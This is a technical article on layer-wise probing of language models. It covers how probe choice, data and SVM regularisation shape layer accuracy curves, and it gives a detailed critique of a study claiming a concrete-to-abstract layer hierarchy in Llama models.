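# Do layer hierarchies in language models depend on the probe? Classifier choice, training data and how to check

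## What a layer-wise probe measures and what a layer hierarchy claims

A large language model processes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Probing is a popular way to study what happens at each layer. A researcher takes the numbers the model computes at one layer, trains a small classifier on them to predict some property of the input text, such as tense or sentiment, and checks how often the classifier is right on texts not used in training. Repeating this at every layer gives a score for each depth. If the scores for simple grammatical properties peak in early layers and those for abstract properties peak in late layers, the researcher may conclude that the model has a layer hierarchy, meaning that different properties are best represented at different depths, in a stated order. Researchers have reported such hierarchies in models ranging from BERT, an early text encoder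 from Google, to Llama. One Llama study used support vector machines as its classifiers.

### From text to layer curve

These models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and look up a vector of numbers for each one. Each layer then adds its output to each token's vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Within a layer, an attention component moves information between tokens' streams, and a feed-forward network processes each token separately. In Llama and other models that generate text from left to right, attention only reaches backwards, so a token's vector can't depend on later tokens. A token's activation at a given layer is the vector the model computes for it there.

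Layer-wise probing then goes like this:

1. Run the model on a set of labelled texts, leaving its weights alone, and save the activations at every layer. A text has many tokens, so the researcher also has to decide which vector stands for the whole text. The last token's activation and the mean over all tokens are common choices.
2. For each layer separately, train a small model, the probe, to predict the label from the activations of some of the texts.
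3. Score each probe on the held-out texts.
4. Plot the score against the layer number. The result is the layer curve.

The idea of training one linear probe per layer goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. The comparison is slightly generous, because a probe must be trained, perhaps on a few hundred examples, before it gives a reading. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes the probing score as a function of the probe, the probe's dataset, the model and the model's training data, so the score can change with the first two even when the model stays the same.

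### Decodable, easier to decode, specialised

Suppose a probe for past tense scores 0.91 at layer 12 of a 32-layer model. A modest interpretation is that past tense is decodable at layer 12. To support this, the researcher needs a held-out score above chance or, preferably, above a sensible baseline. This is often easy to show, because many properties are decodable at almost every layer. *It's How You Ask* (2026) trained logistic regression probes to detect gender-associated features of writing style, and their accuracy stayed above 0.960 from layer 1 through layer 28.

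A stronger claim is that past tense is easier to decode at layer 12 than at the other layers. Supporting it requires results from every layer, obtained with the same probe and the same texts, and the differences between layers must be larger than those a new sample of texts would produce. This comparison is enough for someone who only wants good features for a classifier. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that the best depth was near 50% of the network in Llama 3 and Gemma 3 and around 70% in Qwen3. It also found that picking the best layer, the best component within a layer, or both gave gains of up to 4 percentage points over using the final layer's output.

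Saying that layer 12 specialises in past tense means that it does some work for tense that other layers do not do. A curve of probe accuracy by layer cannot establish this. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A probe at layer 12 can therefore detect tense information that layer 3 added, even if layer 12 contributed nothing. The model may also make no use of that information at any depth. Belinkov stresses that a probe detects a correlation between activations and a property, without showing whether the property plays any part in the model's predictions.

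A layer hierarchy builds on the comparative claim and also requires that the best depth for one property be distinguishable from the best depth for another. People often word it as if it were the specialisation claim.

### Reducing a curve to one layer

To put properties in order, a researcher has to reduce each curve to a single depth. The usual choice is the peak layer, the one with the highest score. Two alternatives are the first layer whose score passes some threshold and the score-weighted mean depth, which is the average of the layer numbers, each weighted by its layer's score.

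Here are invented accuracies for an eight-layer model, with two equally frequent classes, so that guessing gives 0.50:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Sentiment | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The tense curve peaks at layer 6, reaches a threshold of 0.85 at layer 2, and has a weighted mean layer of 32.09 / 6.90, or about 4.65. All three values are calculated correctly. They differ because the score rises sharply at layer 2 and then stays nearly flat, so the threshold marks the rise, while the peak depends on a difference of 0.01 within the flat part. The weighted mean is near the middle, as it is for any nearly flat curve (eight equal scores give exactly 4.5). Subtracting the chance score of 0.50 from every layer first moves the mean to 4.86.

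When the sentiment curve is included, even the order of the properties depends on how the curves are summarized. Tense comes before sentiment by threshold (layer 2 against layer 4), as a believer in hierarchies would expect, and by weighted mean (4.65 against 4.74). By peak layer, sentiment (5) comes before tense (6).

Real curves often have plateaus like this. In *It's How You Ask*, the style probe was at chance on the token vectors, reached 0.962 at layer 1 and peaked at 0.988 at layer 5, so a threshold of 0.95 picks out layer 1 rather than the peak layer. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) used KL divergence to measure how far a probe's predicted distribution over moral frameworks was from the target, so lower is better. The best Llama layer was 63, at 0.1234, but layer 50 reached 0.1241 and 26 of the 81 layers came within 0.005 of the best, so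 calling the peak "late" is correct but not very informative.

In the extreme case, several layers tie for the best score. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher probe score than a random negative one. For Llama, the peak fell between blocks 14 and 17 on three natural-language datasets, but at block 28 on a synthetic dataset. Several late blocks reached an AUROC of 1.000 on the synthetic dataset, so the choice among them was arbitrary, as the paper notes.

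Reporting a range of layers is better than reporting only the peak. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) gives, next to each peak, the earliest layer whose score is within one standard error of it and the unbroken range of layers that reach at least 95% of the peak score. On the invented curves, that range is layers 3 to 8 for tense and layers 5 to 6 for sentiment. The sentiment range lies inside the tense range, so there is little reason to order the two properties by layer. For models of different sizes, *Where meaning lives* (2026) divides the layer number by the total number of layers. It also marks the best layer and maps how far each layer's score falls below the best score.

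### Why a later layer cannot contain more about the text

It is natural to read a rising layer curve as the model learning more about the text as it goes along. Information theory rules this out, at least for the text as a whole. The mutual information I(A; B) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A. The data processing inequality concerns what happens to it under computation: if someone computes Z from Y alone, Z cannot have more mutual information with anything else than Y had. Now let T be the property of interest, H₁ the activations of all tokens at layer 1, and H₂ those at layer 2. The model computes H₂ from H₁ and from no other view of the text. So

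I(T; H₂) ≤ I(T; H₁),

and the same holds at every step up the stack.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) goes further, under the mild assumption that no two sentences give BERT identical vectors. One could then in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, so the inequality becomes an equality, and BERT's output contains exactly as much information about syntax as the raw sentence. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves the assumption for left-to-right models. Under standard initialisation and training, different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. A search of around 5 billion pairs of prompts found no counterexamples. If layer curves over the full set of activations measured information in this sense, they would all be flat.

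The inequality covers all the tokens together, but most probing studies give the probe a single vector, and the information in one vector can increase between layers. In "greed can blind love", an example from Pimentel and colleagues, the initial vector for "love" is the same whether the word is a subject or an object. After attention has brought in information from "greed can blind", the vector at "love" can show that it is an object. (In "love is blind", a left-to-right model has no words before "love" to draw on, so later layers can't add information at that token.) Averages over tokens can also gain information, since the mean at layer 2 depends on more than just the mean at layer 1.

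At the last token, though, the exception may apply only in the earliest layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the last-token activations of all their test prompts were already distinct at layer 1. The smallest distance between any two was 0.001 at layer 1 and 0.620 at the final layer. This comparison is only suggestive, because raw distances also grow when the vectors get longer. But it is consistent with the last-token activation containing the whole prompt after one layer, in a form that a small probe would struggle to decode.

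### Usable information

Information can become easier to use from one layer to the next. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the same image file as hexadecimal code. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph is useful to a person who needs to recognize the lion. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, they found that the error of a linear probe fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Probe error also fell from 8% to 2% along the layers of a small digit-recognition network with random weights, so some improvement occurs even without training the network.

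Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn the intuition into a definition. Fix a family V of allowed predictors, for instance all linear classifiers with probability outputs. Let Hᵥ(Y | X) be the lowest average log loss that any member of V can achieve when predicting Y from X, and let Hᵥ(Y) be the lowest it can achieve without any input. The usable information is the difference:

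Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information and the data processing inequality applies, but if V is restricted, computation can create usable information. Their example is an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the message's topic as the plain text does, although a topic classifier can only work with the plain text. On this view, a linear probe's curve across layers tracks how far the model has converted a property into linear form.

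The definition makes the dependence on the probe explicit, but it is less explicit about the dependence on the sample. It assumes the best predictor in V for the true distribution, and a researcher has only a finite set of texts with which to find that predictor. Xu and colleagues bound the resulting error; the bound typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples and is looser for more complex families. The error can be large enough to produce results that are impossible in theory. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context and so cannot, in theory, contain more information about a word's part of speech than BERT does. In Turkish, their probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. They attribute such reversals to the finite training set. *A Bayesian Framework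 for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) addresses this by defining information relative to an agent who has seen a particular dataset.

Even with the same model, probe family and texts, the curve can change shape depending on exactly what the probe measures. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) used linear probes on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and found that part-of-speech information declined in the later layers. The paper then also gave the probe the initial word vectors, to measure only the information each layer contained beyond those vectors. This contextual part-of-speech information remained available much deeper into the network.

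Ease of extraction was not the obvious target from the start. Pimentel and colleagues begin by treating a probe as an estimator of mutual information, which means that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can get, however complex. They then show where this leads: a perfect probe would reveal something about the language and nothing about the model's representations. So they end by recommending that probing research pursue ease of extraction instead, though they leave the job of defining it to others. Hewitt and colleagues conclude more bluntly that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. For layer curves that seems hard to avoid, since mutual information leaves little to compare between layers. A layer curve measures how easily a given probe extracts a property from a given sample of activations. (With a support vector machine scored by accuracy, it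 is a looser cousin of Iᵥ, which needs probabilities and log loss.)

### Where the hierarchy claim comes from

Alain and Bengio probed each network for one property, the image class, and found that it became steadily easier to read in deeper layers. The claim that different properties follow an order became well known mainly through Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They tested eight labelling tasks on 24-layer BERT and reported a natural progression: parts of speech first, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

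Tenney and colleagues derived this order from two measures that combine layers. They thought single-layer probes unsuitable because information about a phrase may be spread over several layers. The first measure let a probe learn a weighted mix of all layers and took the weights' centre of gravity. The second trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by how much adding that layer improved the score. Both measures gave the same order, but at quite different depths. For many tasks the improvements came mostly in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early improvements to easy examples that probes can resolve from shallow cues. They described the work as exploratory and showed individual sentences that broke the order. In one about a player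 who "smoked toronto", the probes first labelled Toronto a city and switched to the sports team only after its semantic role was clear.

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the exercise in Dutch, with a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, and found roughly the same pipeline. For 85% of the test tokens, all 26 of their part-of-speech probes (13 depths in two models) gave the right answer, so every difference between layers came from the remaining 1,720 tokens. Among those, scores for closed word classes such as determiners levelled off around the sixth layer. Nouns were easy to identify in early layers, accuracy on verbs kept improving for longer, and accuracy on adjectives and adverbs fell in the later layers. Part-of-speech information was therefore spread across more layers than its peak suggested. Later studies also challenged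 the BERT order itself.

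## A hierarchy found with SVM probes in Llama models

The best-known evidence for a layer hierarchy comes from BERT. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, looked for one in two newer models, Llama-3.2-3b (28 layers) and Llama-3.3-70b-Instruct (80 layers). He criticized earlier work for mostly using old models and for usually tracking one kind of information at a time, which can't reveal a gradient from concrete to abstract. His study covers properties of single objects, relations between two items, and analogies among four. In the smaller model, object properties were best represented in layers 2 to 7, relations in layers 8 to 12, and analogies in layers 10 to 15.

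The design is simple, and Bogdan is open about results that don't fit the hierarchy. But almost every choice that could move a peak varies across the experiments, so the order of the peaks is hard to interpret.

### The experiments on the small model

Bogdan feeds the model short texts and records activations in three places at each layer: the residual stream as it enters the layer, the vector that attention adds to it, and the vector that the feed-forward network adds. He trains a separate probe on each. Because he records the residual stream before the layer changes it, the residual stream at layer 1 is just the word vectors, and at layer 7 it reflects the first six layers.

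The single-object texts are two words long, such as "An apple". The labels come from CSLB's *Property Norms*, a Cambridge dataset in which 30 people per concept listed properties of 638 concrete things. Bogdan kept the 300 objects with the most properties and 20 of the most common properties, such as being edible. For each property, he trained a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, to predict whether an object has it. He used six-fold cross-validation, which means training on five sixths of the objects, testing on the rest, and rotating until every object has been tested. A label of 0 only means that the participants did not list the property, since someone describing a dog, for example, may not think to mention that it has ears.

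Average accuracy over the 20 properties peaked in layers 2 to 7, fell, and rose again in the final layers. Bogdan suggests that the final rise comes from the model preparing to predict the next word. It is a little surprising that the peak isn't at layer 1, since the word "apple" alone should be enough to tell whether the thing is edible. One of his explanations is that the model needs a few layers to join the pieces of words that its tokenizer has split, such as "app" and "le".

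Three datasets cover relations between two items. For the one from Bogdan's own research group, people had rated from 1 to 4 how likely an object is to be found in a scene (a tractor on a farm is likely, for example, and a poker table in a prison unlikely). Bogdan turned the 342 pairs into texts of the form "In a [scene], an [object]" and used ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to predict the mean rating from the activation at the object. All pairs with the same object stayed in the same fold, so the probe couldn't improve its score by learning that tractors tend to get high ratings. The residual stream score peaked at layer 11. The plainer wording "A [scene] and [object]" gave a similar curve with a smaller drop after the peak.

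The word-pair dataset has sixty pairs, such as "church" and "organ", which people had rated for relatedness on a four-point scale. Bogdan used each pair in both orders, for a total of 120 texts. He describes training an SVM on them in the paper, but a ridge regression in a later forum post, *I have been poking around with LLMs, and I found some results*. In both accounts, the peak is consistent with the one for objects and scenes.

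The remaining pairs combine a food (plant or meat) with an animal (herbivore or carnivore), and the label is whether the animal would eat the food. Bogdan trained the SVM on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, then did the reverse. This is a good control because every food changes its label between training and test, so a probe that had only learned to spot plants would fail on the test animals. He standardised the activations with respect to the food to make the transfer possible. Accuracy peaked at layer 10.

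For the top level Bogdan had chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT generate fifty analogies, which he wrote out as texts like "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken". Each analogy has three other valid orders (tree and seed, chicken and egg, for instance), which gives 200 valid texts. He then made two kinds of invalid text:

- Easy: swap the second and fourth items, so that a seed goes with a chicken and an egg with a tree. Either pair on its own gives the error away.
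- Hard: swap the third and fourth items, so that a seed and a tree go with a chicken and an egg. Both pairs make sense separately, and only a comparison between them reveals that one runs backwards.

The paper implies but doesn't explicitly state that every valid order has its own invalid partner. If so, each word appears in each position equally often in both classes, and a probe can't succeed by recognizing single words.

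| Content | Data | Label | Class balance | Probe | Activation taken at | Cross-validation | Peak layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 300 objects, 20 properties | property listed or not | not stated, differs by property | SVM | the object | 6 folds | 2–7 |
| Object and scene | 342 pairs | mean rating, 1 to 4 | no classes | ridge regression | the object | 6 folds, grouped by object | 11 |
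| Word pair | 60 pairs, both orders | relatedness | not stated | SVM (paper), ridge regression (post) | not stated | not stated | similar to object and scene |
| Food and animal | number not stated | would eat or not | not stated | SVM | not stated | 2 folds, herbivores and carnivores | 10 |
| Analogy, first pair only | 50 analogies, 4 valid orders each | valid or easy invalid | not stated | SVM | second item | not stated | about 10 |
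| Analogy, easy | same | valid or easy invalid | not stated | SVM | fourth item | not stated | about 12 |
| Analogy, hard | same | valid or hard invalid | not stated | SVM | fourth item (implied) | not stated | similar to easy |
| Any level plus filler | as above | as above | as above | not restated | last word of the filler | not restated | deeper than without filler |

### What changes along with the level of abstraction

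The content gets more abstract down the table, but most of the data and methods change too. The single objects have yes-or-no labels, ordinary folds and 300 texts, while the object-scene pairs have graded ratings, a regression and grouped folds. The word-pair probe has only 120 texts, and the analogies are reorderings of the same fifty items. Class balance also varies, since one property may apply to many of the 300 objects and another to few, and the object-scene ratings have no classes. These differences confound the comparison between levels, so abstraction is only one of several possible reasons the peak moves from layers 2–7 to layer 11.

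The gap between single objects and pairs is probably still real for this model, at least in where such probes do best. The tests on pairs also differ from each other in classifier, number of texts and folds, yet they all peak at around layer 10 or 11. If the classifier or the folds caused the late peak, the peaks should have been scattered across layers. Some delay is also unavoidable, because attention first has to bring information about the farm into the vector at "tractor".

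It is less clear that the gap reflects abstraction, because every test on pairs needs information from two words, while the single-object test needs only one. Bogdan did not test a shallow property of two words, such as whether they start with the same letter, and such a property might peak just as late.

The evidence for the step from pairs to analogies is much weaker. The reported ranges overlap in layers 10 to 12, and Bogdan calls the differences subtle. The fairest comparisons in the study are within his analogy dataset, and they do not support the hierarchy. With easy invalids, the peak is near layer 10 when he takes the activation at the second item and near layer 12 when he takes it at the fourth. The texts, labels and classifier type are the same. At the fourth item, a probe can still succeed by detecting that an egg and a tree don't belong together, which is a relation between two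 items. So the peak moved by about two layers although the task did not require more abstraction. The hard invalids do require more, since the probe has to detect a mismatch between the pairs, but their peak is about as late as that of the easy ones.

Given these results, the position where Bogdan takes the activation could explain the whole gap between pairs and analogies. The results don't prove this, because the model may compare all four items even when two would be enough, and then the easy test would measure analogies too. According to a footnote, adding filler before the target text had virtually no effect on SVM accuracies. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that a late position in the text is enough to change the result. The explanation could still hold if the content of the earlier text matters, since another pair of related words differs from constant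 filler.

Filler after the target text has a large effect. Bogdan took texts from all three levels and added about 100 words of musing, beginning "I thought about this for a long while". He used the same filler throughout, apart from small grammatical changes to the opening words, and took the activation at its last word, "explore". The probe still had to predict whether the apple was edible or the two items were related. Accuracy stayed considerably above chance, but the curves shifted towards deeper layers.

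Adding 100 words of filler doesn't make being edible a more abstract property. A deep peak can therefore mean that a property is abstract, or only that the model has to carry it from far back in the text. Bogdan also writes that deep layers may compress earlier text without any meaningful abstraction, and he counts this against a steady hierarchy. The same caution applies to his main result, because the position of the word he reads also changes there. He takes the activation at the second word of "An apple", the fifth word of "In a desert, a bug", and the eleventh word of the seed-and-chicken text. In the pairs and analogies, the probe also depends on words before the one he reads.

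### Two peaks in the larger model

Bogdan repeated several of the tests on Llama-3.3-70b-Instruct. This model did about as well as the small one on the easier tasks and better on the difficult ones, including food and animals, hard analogies and the texts with filler. Its accuracy curves also had a different shape. In all four tests of relations and analogies, accuracy peaked around layers 12 to 16, dipped, and peaked again around layers 25 to 33. The two peaks are clearest in the attention and feed-forward outputs.

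In the 80-layer model, the two peaks lie at 15–20% and 31–41% of the depth. Relations between two items lie at 29–43% in the small model, so the second peak is roughly where the small model would suggest, and the first is new. A study that kept only the highest-scoring layer would miss that there are two peaks. Bogdan gives the same two ranges for relations and for analogies, so the order between them, already weak in the small model, is not clear in the large one.

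He looked for an explanation in the texts with filler. In the attention outputs, accuracy on the buried content rises in the layers where accuracy on the short texts dips, and in the residual stream it is highest around layer 35. One possibility he offers is that the model has two hierarchies, one for phrases and sentences and another for the wider context, which builds on the first. Another is that the model uses the wider context to update what it had worked out about the short phrase. He labels both as speculation. (He also reports that accuracies alternate between adjacent layers in the upper half of the model.)

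Bogdan calls the double peak an emergent property of scaling, meaning it appears in a large model and not in a small one. Two models are weak evidence for that, especially as the large one is instruction-tuned and the small one, judging by its name, is a base model. According to the forum post, the results replicate in Qwen-2.5-72b, another 80-layer model, but not in DeepSeek-V2.5, which has 236 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't produce the double peak. DeepSeek-V2.5 may differ because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks. The post has no numbers for either model, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek-V2.5 had a single peak, a different order or no clear pattern.

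### The grammar tests

Accounts of layer hierarchies usually put syntax first. Bogdan ran three tests of this, judged the results inconclusive, and left them out of the main text. They appear in a footnote:

- Telling past, present and future tense apart worked best in layers 3 to 5.
- Telling correct phrases from incorrect ones, such as "I are", worked best in layers 3 and 4.
- For simple against perfect tense, the score rose until layer 14 and stayed at its maximum through the remaining layers.

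Two of the three peaks are early, which is consistent with the hierarchy, but they fall within the range for single objects (2 to 7), so they don't put grammar before word meaning. The perfect tense peaks later than relations between two items, and as late as analogies. It may belong later because it is itself a relation between two words, "has" and "eaten". But if we decide how abstract a property is after seeing where it peaks, the hierarchy can fit almost any result.

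Bogdan deserves credit for reporting the tests, but a reader who skips the footnotes sees a tidier order than the full set of experiments produced. The semantic tests agree with one another, but the perfect tense is a clear exception in the small model.

### What a replication would have to guess

Someone who wanted to repeat the study would find the texts and datasets fairly well described, but not the probes. The paper does not state:

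- the SVM's kernel, which determines whether the boundary between classes is straight or curved (Bogdan writes that he looks for information encoded "linearly", which suggests a linear kernel)
- the value of C, the setting that fixes the cost of margin violations, or the strength of the penalty in the ridge regressions
- whether he rescaled the activations before training, except in the food-and-animal test
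- how many of the 300 objects have each property
- how he turned relatedness ratings into classes for the SVM
- error bars, or any test of whether two peaks differ by more than chance.

It is also unclear how the ridge regressions were scored. Bogdan refers to "accuracies" throughout the post, but a regression on ratings has no accuracy in the usual sense, and he mentions R², the share of variance that the regression explains, in a footnote. Readers can still compare the layers at which the curves peak, but not the curves' heights. He wrote that he had not yet released the code and would prepare it if there was interest.

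The paper and the post also differ in how they describe the method. For word pairs, Bogdan uses an SVM in one and ridge regression in the other. For single objects whose word is split into several tokens, he averages the tokens in the paper, which loose analyses suggested was better, and takes the final token in the post. The reported peaks are the same or similar in both cases, which is mild evidence that these choices don't matter much here if he ran both versions, but no evidence if one of the descriptions is a mistake.

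Small changes in wording affect the scores. Bogdan found that "An apple" gave accuracies 1 to 2 percentage points higher than "apple" alone. This isn't direct evidence that wording changes which layer peaks, but a difference of this size could matter where accuracy is nearly flat across layers.

### Related findings by other groups

Nobody outside the project appears to have published a replication or reanalysis. A few later studies examine similar questions with other methods, and their results at best partially support the hierarchy.

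The closest study in method is *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026), which used probes on Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 for relations such as antonymy (hot and cold) and hyponymy (a dog is a kind of animal). Antonyms were the easiest to detect and synonyms the hardest in all three models. The peak layers varied, with no consistent order across relations. The curves' centres of mass were all near the middle of the model, as they would be for any nearly flat curves. These results don't contradict Bogdan, who would expect similar depths for all these relations because each is between two items, but they show how unstable peaks can be within a single level.

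Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, studied texts such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to" in Llama-2-13b, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. For this part, they copied an activation into another prompt and let the model describe it in words, without training a probe. They then checked whether the description contained facts about the entity or the relation between the two entities. At the second entity (Jane Austen), both kinds of information followed a similar course, lasting into the mid-upper layers when the model solved the analogy. At the third entity (1984), the relation remained readable into the upper layers, after facts about the entity had faded. The order in which the two fade therefore again depends on which word is examined.

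Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, tested six models, including Llama-3.2-3B, by changing activations. For example, they might take the activation at "turmeric" from a sentence about a yellow spice, insert it into "The color of a cherry is" in place of the activation at "cherry", and measure how much this raises the model's score for "yellow". They computed each concept's average depth from the five layers with the largest effects, then compared narrow concepts with the broader categories above them. In Llama-3.2-3B, the narrow concept came first in 58% of cases for animals and about 78% for food and trees. Most combinations of model and category fell between 61% and 78%, but trees in Llama-2-7B reached only 22%. This fits a loose tendency for specific concepts to come before general ones. However, Almeida and colleagues define abstraction differently from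 Bogdan. They treat "animal" as more abstract than "dog" because it is a broader category, whereas Bogdan's study treats an analogy as more abstract than a relation because it involves more items.

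## How an SVM turns a layer's activations into an accuracy

Bogdan does not state SVM settings such as C, and these can affect the comparison between layers. An SVM is sensitive to the scale of its inputs, and activations usually get larger with depth. Using the same setting at every layer can therefore amount to using a different classifier at each one, in which case the accuracy curve across layers partly reflects the classifier.

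### The objective

Each text has an activation x, a vector of d numbers, and a label y, which is +1 if the text has the property and −1 if it doesn't. A linear SVM has a weight vector w and an intercept b, and it predicts the property when w·x + b is positive. Training finds the w and b that minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)),

where the sum runs over the training texts.

The quantity y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is right. If it is at least 1, the text lies clearly on the correct side of the boundary and its hinge loss is 0. The loss is between 0 and 1 for a text on the correct side but close to the boundary, and more than 1 for a misclassified text. The points where w·x + b equals 1 or −1 form the edges of a strip around the boundary, and a text violates the margin if it lies inside the strip or beyond it on the wrong side.

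The strip is 2/‖w‖ wide, so a smaller ½‖w‖² means a wider margin. C sets how heavily violations are penalized, so a larger C gives a narrower margin with fewer violations.

If C is so small that every training text violates the margin, and the classes are equally large, w points from the mean of the negative texts to the mean of the positive ones. If the classes are separable and C is large enough, the SVM finds the widest margin that no training text violates, and raising C further changes nothing. With one text in each class, a distance D apart, C is large enough once it reaches 2/D².

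### More dimensions than texts

An activation in Llama-3.2-3b has d = 3,072 coordinates, and Bogdan's single-object test has 300 texts. With so few texts, a linear boundary can separate the two classes however the researcher assigns the labels. The boundary separates them if w·x + b equals the label, +1 or −1, for every text. This gives one equation per text, in d + 1 unknowns (the d weights in w and the intercept b). Up to d + 1 such equations always have a solution if the activations are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on.

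Thomas Cover worked out the general case in 1965 by counting how many labellings a linear boundary can produce. For 2(d + 1) points in general position in d dimensions, it can produce exactly half of all possible labellings. In 3,072 dimensions, it can produce every labelling of 3,073 texts and half of all labellings of 6,146.

An SVM with a large C can therefore reach 100% training accuracy on "edible" at practically every layer, and also on labels assigned by coin toss. It falls short mainly when texts with different labels have identical activations. For example, valid and invalid analogies that end in the same word have identical activations until attention brings in the earlier words.

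Training accuracy is therefore useless for comparing layers. Held-out accuracy is informative, but it depends on which of the infinitely many separating boundaries the SVM picks, and that choice depends on the margin and C. The user guide for scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, calls the choice of kernel and regularisation crucial when features greatly outnumber samples. This is the case in most layer-wise probing with a few hundred texts.

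### One C, two layers

Suppose two layers arrange the texts in exactly the same way, except that the activations at the second are s times as long. The SVM at the second layer minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·sx + b)).

Now write v for sw. Then w·sx is v·x, and ‖w‖² is ‖v‖²/s², so the objective becomes

(1/s²) [ ½‖v‖² + s²C Σ max(0, 1 − y(v·x + b)) ].

The factor 1/s² in front doesn't affect which v and b are best, and the rest is the first layer's objective with s²C in place of C. Multiplying all activations by s is therefore equivalent to multiplying C by s².

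If the activations have norm (length) 10 at the first layer and 50 at the second, s is 5, and setting C = 1 at the second layer has the same effect as setting C = 25 at the first. The same applies to the ridge regressions that Bogdan used for graded ratings, where a penalty of λ on the longer activations has the same effect as a penalty of λ/s² on the shorter ones.

A 25-fold difference in C does not necessarily change any predictions. If two texts with opposite labels are 5 apart at the first layer and 25 apart at the second, the formula 2/D² gives thresholds of 0.08 and 0.0032. C = 1 is above both thresholds, and the two SVMs classify every text alike. C = 0.01 is above only the second layer's threshold. Real datasets have higher thresholds than this example suggests if some texts with opposite labels have very similar activations.

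When the difference does matter, it can create the appearance of a hierarchy. If C is fixed and activations grow with depth, regularisation gets weaker at later layers. A property that separates the class means widely will score well regardless. A subtler property may depend on small differences between activations, which a probe can only use if its weights are large. Strong regularisation keeps the weights small, so such a property could score better at a later layer even if an earlier one represents it equally well. Abstract properties are often subtle in this sense, so this artefact would tend to make them score better at later layers, as people who believe in a hierarchy expect.

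*Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) shows the mechanism in a real probe, which used ridge regression to read a count from 0 to 256 from an activation. After the first layer, the activations for neighbouring counts were close together. As the penalty weakened, the norm of the probe's weights rose and held-out accuracy at first improved. Because activations differ in scale between depths, the paper defines its penalties relative to the scale at each depth.

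### How much activations grow

Growth with depth is common, but its size varies a lot between models. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, describe an increase of often several orders of magnitude between the word vectors and the final layers. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives more modest figures for the range of layers it analysed:

| Model | Growth in norm | Equivalent change in C |
|---|---|---|
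| GPT-2 small | 4.3 times | 18 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.4 times | 19 times |

The last column is the square of the growth. It assumes that the differences between texts grow at the same rate as the norm, which may not be true. If most of a layer's norm comes from a component that all texts share, the intercept can absorb that component, and the layer's effective scale is smaller than its norm. It's better to measure the scale after subtracting the mean activation.

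Growth follows from how the residual stream works. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) writes out the squared norm after a layer adds its update f to the stream r:

‖r + f‖² = ‖r‖² + 2 r·f + ‖f‖².

The last term is never negative, so the norm grows unless the update points far enough against the stream. The paper found roughly exponential growth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) adds that when updates point in nearly the same direction as the original word vector, as they can early in training, the norm grows roughly linearly with the number of layers. Its standard models reached norms up to 120 times those of versions designed to prevent the growth.

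This size has little direct effect on the next layer. In Llama and similar models, each attention or feed-forward block first rescales its input to a fixed length. A probe trained on the raw residual stream has no such step, so its score can depend on the size that the model divides out before using the activation.

### A few very large coordinates

Some activations are large because a few coordinates have extreme values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these "massive activations" through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add the extreme values, the residual stream carries them through most of the network, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding the opposite values. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, they appear at layer 7 and disappear in layers 35 and 36.

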